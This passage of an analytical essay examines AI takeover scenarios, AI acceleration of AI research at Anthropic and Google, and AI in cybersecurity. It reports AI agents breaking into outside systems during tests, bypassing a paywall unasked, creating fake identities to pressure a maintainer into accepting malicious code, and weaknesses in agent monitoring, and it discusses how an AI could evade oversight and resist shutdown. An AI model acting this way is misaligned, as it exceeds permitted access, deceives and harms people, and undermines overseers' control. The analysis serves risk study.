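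The same analysis argued that the scenario leaves out rivalry between states. At 2021 prices, the training run that Karnofsky assumes would have cost about $10 trillion. If the price of computation halved every 2.5 to 4 years, it would still cost about $160 billion to $740 billion in 2036. The critic therefore expected governments to be heavily involved and treat the project as a matter of national security. They might build fortified data centres with their own power supplies to protect the AI from foreign attack, which would give it the kind of refuge that Karnofsky's AI systems have to find by renting servers or deceiving their owners.

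Rivalry could also hinder a takeover. A state that feared its rival's AI might attack the data centres before the copies were ready, and a lead of six months to two years might be too short to turn research into weapons. The critic still considered a takeover plausible but concluded that it did not depend on hundreds of millions of copies.

Both scenarios require abilities that AI systems seemed to lack in early 2026. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026). Axios reports that systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Running faster or in more copies would not necessarily give them any of these abilities.

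## AI in use in research and cybersecurity

By late 2026 AI systems were doing a great deal of AI research and hacking, two kinds of work that takeover scenarios rely on. Both take place mostly inside computers, where working fast and in large numbers should help most, so they are the best available test of how much overall advantage large component advantages produce.

### Code output and the pace of progress

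According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average.

The 90% figure is Claude's share of output, so it doesn't measure how much output has grown. If engineers still wrote as much as in 2024 and Claude wrote nine times that amount, Claude's share would be 90%, but total output would be only 10 times the 2024 level.

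METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale.

Dividing 45 by 2 would not measure how much of the extra code was wasted, because the two figures have different baselines and code is only one input to research. A count of lines also doesn't measure the code's value. AI often writes longer programs than people do, and engineers now ask for tests and small tools that they would never have written by hand. Some of the code also goes into products that Anthropic sells.

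Doubling the pace of progress can also much more than double the gain. Suppose a year of progress used to be worth a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. At twice the pace, a year is worth two such increases, or a hundredfold.

### How 45 times the code could double the pace

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate to infer how much AI is helping researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

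Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Research labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' work by about 10, as if each researcher worked ten times as fast. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less because they would have to coordinate, and she doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

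The same calculation can start from the amount of code. Suppose writing code matters as much as everything else an engineer does, the elasticity is again 1, and AI helps only with the code. Then 45 times as much code multiplies research labour by √45, or 6.7, and algorithmic progress by √6.7, or 2.6. Cotra's figures imply that algorithms normally account for between half and two-thirds of progress, so overall progress becomes 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. The other rows of the table assume that only part of the code is useful.

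| Useful code per engineer | Research labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 times (all of it) | 6.7 times | 2.6 times | 1.8–2.1 times |
| 22.5 times (half) | 4.7 times | 2.2 times | 1.6–1.8 times |
| 4.5 times (a tenth) | 2.1 times | 1.5 times | 1.2–1.3 times |

The weights are guesses, so the close match in the first row is partly luck. But the table shows that both reported figures could be accurate. An enormous advantage in one input shrinks at each stage that also depends on something else, even if no stage is completely blocked.

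Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models multiply their output by about 12, which Cotra notes is close to her figure, but this estimate is weak support for it. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial also believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

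### How reliable the estimate is

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

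The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The choice of baseline may matter too. Epoch AI finds that its public index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. METR's baseline begins six months before the first reasoning models, so it may include a period of unusually slow progress. Epoch AI's finding also shows that a new technique can more than double the pace without AI doing the research.

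METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Recent unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and then continued at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that public models alone could support that interpretation.

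Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

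An earlier disclosure shows why access matters. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but says those models may already have crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

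### Google's different result

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's AI research, although AI has automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

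By late November the company's message had changed. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next generation of models.

Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, so AI could be a major factor in its progress even if that progress isn't accelerating. The laboratory may also have started to speed up after it finished the report. I give the report more weight because it measured the pace, while a faster release schedule can just mean that a company releases more versions.

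### Whether scarce chips will limit the acceleration

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power were too far apart to show whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration. METR's result narrows the range a little.

If the elasticity is below 1, algorithmic progress has a maximum speed, however much labour AI adds. The table uses the formula with equal weights and assumes computing power keeps growing at its old rate. The last column again assumes algorithms account for half to two-thirds of normal progress.

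| Elasticity | Fastest possible algorithmic progress | Fastest possible overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 times | 1.3–1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5–1.7 times |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times | 1.9–2.2 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 4.5–5.7 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

If overall progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. That would be impossible at an elasticity of 0.5 or less. At 0.6, Anthropic would already be close to its maximum speed, while at 0.75 or above it could still accelerate a great deal. METR's lowest plausible figure, 1.3, would be possible even at 0.4. These limits would also rise if AI could get more out of each experiment.

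*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her model, the easy ideas also run out faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old rate.

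If Anthropic's models took over much more of the research during 2027 and progress stayed at about twice the old rate, a chip bottleneck would be a likely explanation. If progress instead rose to four times the old rate without faster growth in computing power, that would almost rule out an elasticity of 0.6 or below. Even then, the finding might apply only to work that a computer can score. Epoch AI cautions that tasks with hard-to-verify results may not have sped up as much as mathematics and programming.

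### Human attention as a bottleneck

People are another bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled again. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and managers now look for judgement more than technical expertise in new staff.

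AI had also started to direct some of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI R&D, with people leading the rest (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company based this estimate on ratings by its own models. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw signs that it soon might.

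A company can remove this bottleneck more easily than a chip shortage, because it can stop reading the AI's work. That would speed up research but also remove one of the main ways to notice an AI working against its developer. Every laboratory that fears its competitors has a reason to accept that risk. In *AI 2027*, the company loses control at a similar point, when its staff can no longer follow the research its AI systems do.

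### Break-ins by AI agents

AI agents have entered real systems without anyone intending them to. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

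Other cases had different causes. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, though the prime minister called the direct effects minor. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts for an internal statistics project, though nobody had asked it to. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a British government test to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. METR has investigated how agents behaved and collaborated in a separate hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

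These incidents show that AI agents can get into systems and may do so against their developers' wishes. But getting in is only one step towards taking control, because an agent would also have to stay hidden or resist removal to keep control. Most of these agents were pursuing a narrow task that someone had given them. The tests also supplied much of what the agents needed, such as computing power, tools and time.

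The public record may overstate or understate what agents can do. Failed break-ins rarely become news, which makes agents look more capable than they are, but successful ones become known only if somebody notices and reports them. The Australian government did not hear about the June breach until September. Companies might also miss some incidents, since METR and the research group Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems.

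### Whether attackers or defenders have gained more

AI has also found serious flaws in systems that experts considered safe. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved the strength of the keys in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

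At the price of Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, that sum would have kept about 150 copies writing for the whole 60 hours. This rough comparison leaves out the cost of the text that models read, but it suggests that the number of copies may have mattered as much as their speed. The discovery helped defenders, because HAWK was not yet in use and its designers withdrew it the next day. If an attacker had secretly found the same flaw after banks and governments had adopted HAWK, the attacker could have used it against them.

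In October, researchers using OpenAI and Google models to check software found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

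Defenders did well in both cases because they found the flaws first. But once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so speed helps them too. If half of the sites that are still vulnerable install the fix every three days, attackers who need six days to prepare will find 25% of sites exposed, while attackers who use AI to prepare in one day will find 79%. If automatic updates reach half of the remaining sites every six hours, the faster attackers will find only about 6%. AI's effect on security therefore depends heavily on how quickly ordinary organisations can install fixes, and AI-assisted audits do little to speed that up.

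Two successes are too few to show that AI favours defenders in general. In both cases, the people with access to the best models were mostly trying to improve security. Defenders keep this advantage until attackers have equally good models.

### How long a lead lasts

Attackers may not have to wait long for downloadable models that match today's best closed ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores on December 3, 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and no company can switch it off.

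A short lead time makes dominance harder for both a developer and an AI. An AI would have to use its lead within a few months, before its opponents had tools of similar quality. That might be long enough to break into many computer systems, but not to build factories or replace the workers who run power stations. An AI that waited for people to trust it, as the one in *AI 2027* does, could lose its lead.

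METR's time horizon gives an idea of how much such a lead matters. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and the table compares this with a doubling time of about 1.8 months.

| Leader's head start | Leader's horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months | Leader's horizon if it doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times the follower's | 3.2 times |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 times | 12 times |
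| 12 months | 10 times | 102 times |

At the current pace of progress, a three-month lead is modest. Faster progress would make it much more valuable, unless followers could also speed up by using published discoveries. Kokotajlo overlooked this possibility in the original argument.

The true lead may also be longer than three months, because both gaps compare models that the public can use. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users do. If the best unreleased model were nine months ahead of its public counterpart, the gap to the best downloadable model would be a year. Nobody has published a measurement of that gap.

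When several companies have strong unreleased models, one company's lead over its closest rival can be much shorter than its lead over the public. Dominance depends more on the lead over that rival, because the rival could use equally capable AI against the company.

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, part of the company's lead depends on methods that others could copy, and a leak or theft could quickly end that part of the lead.
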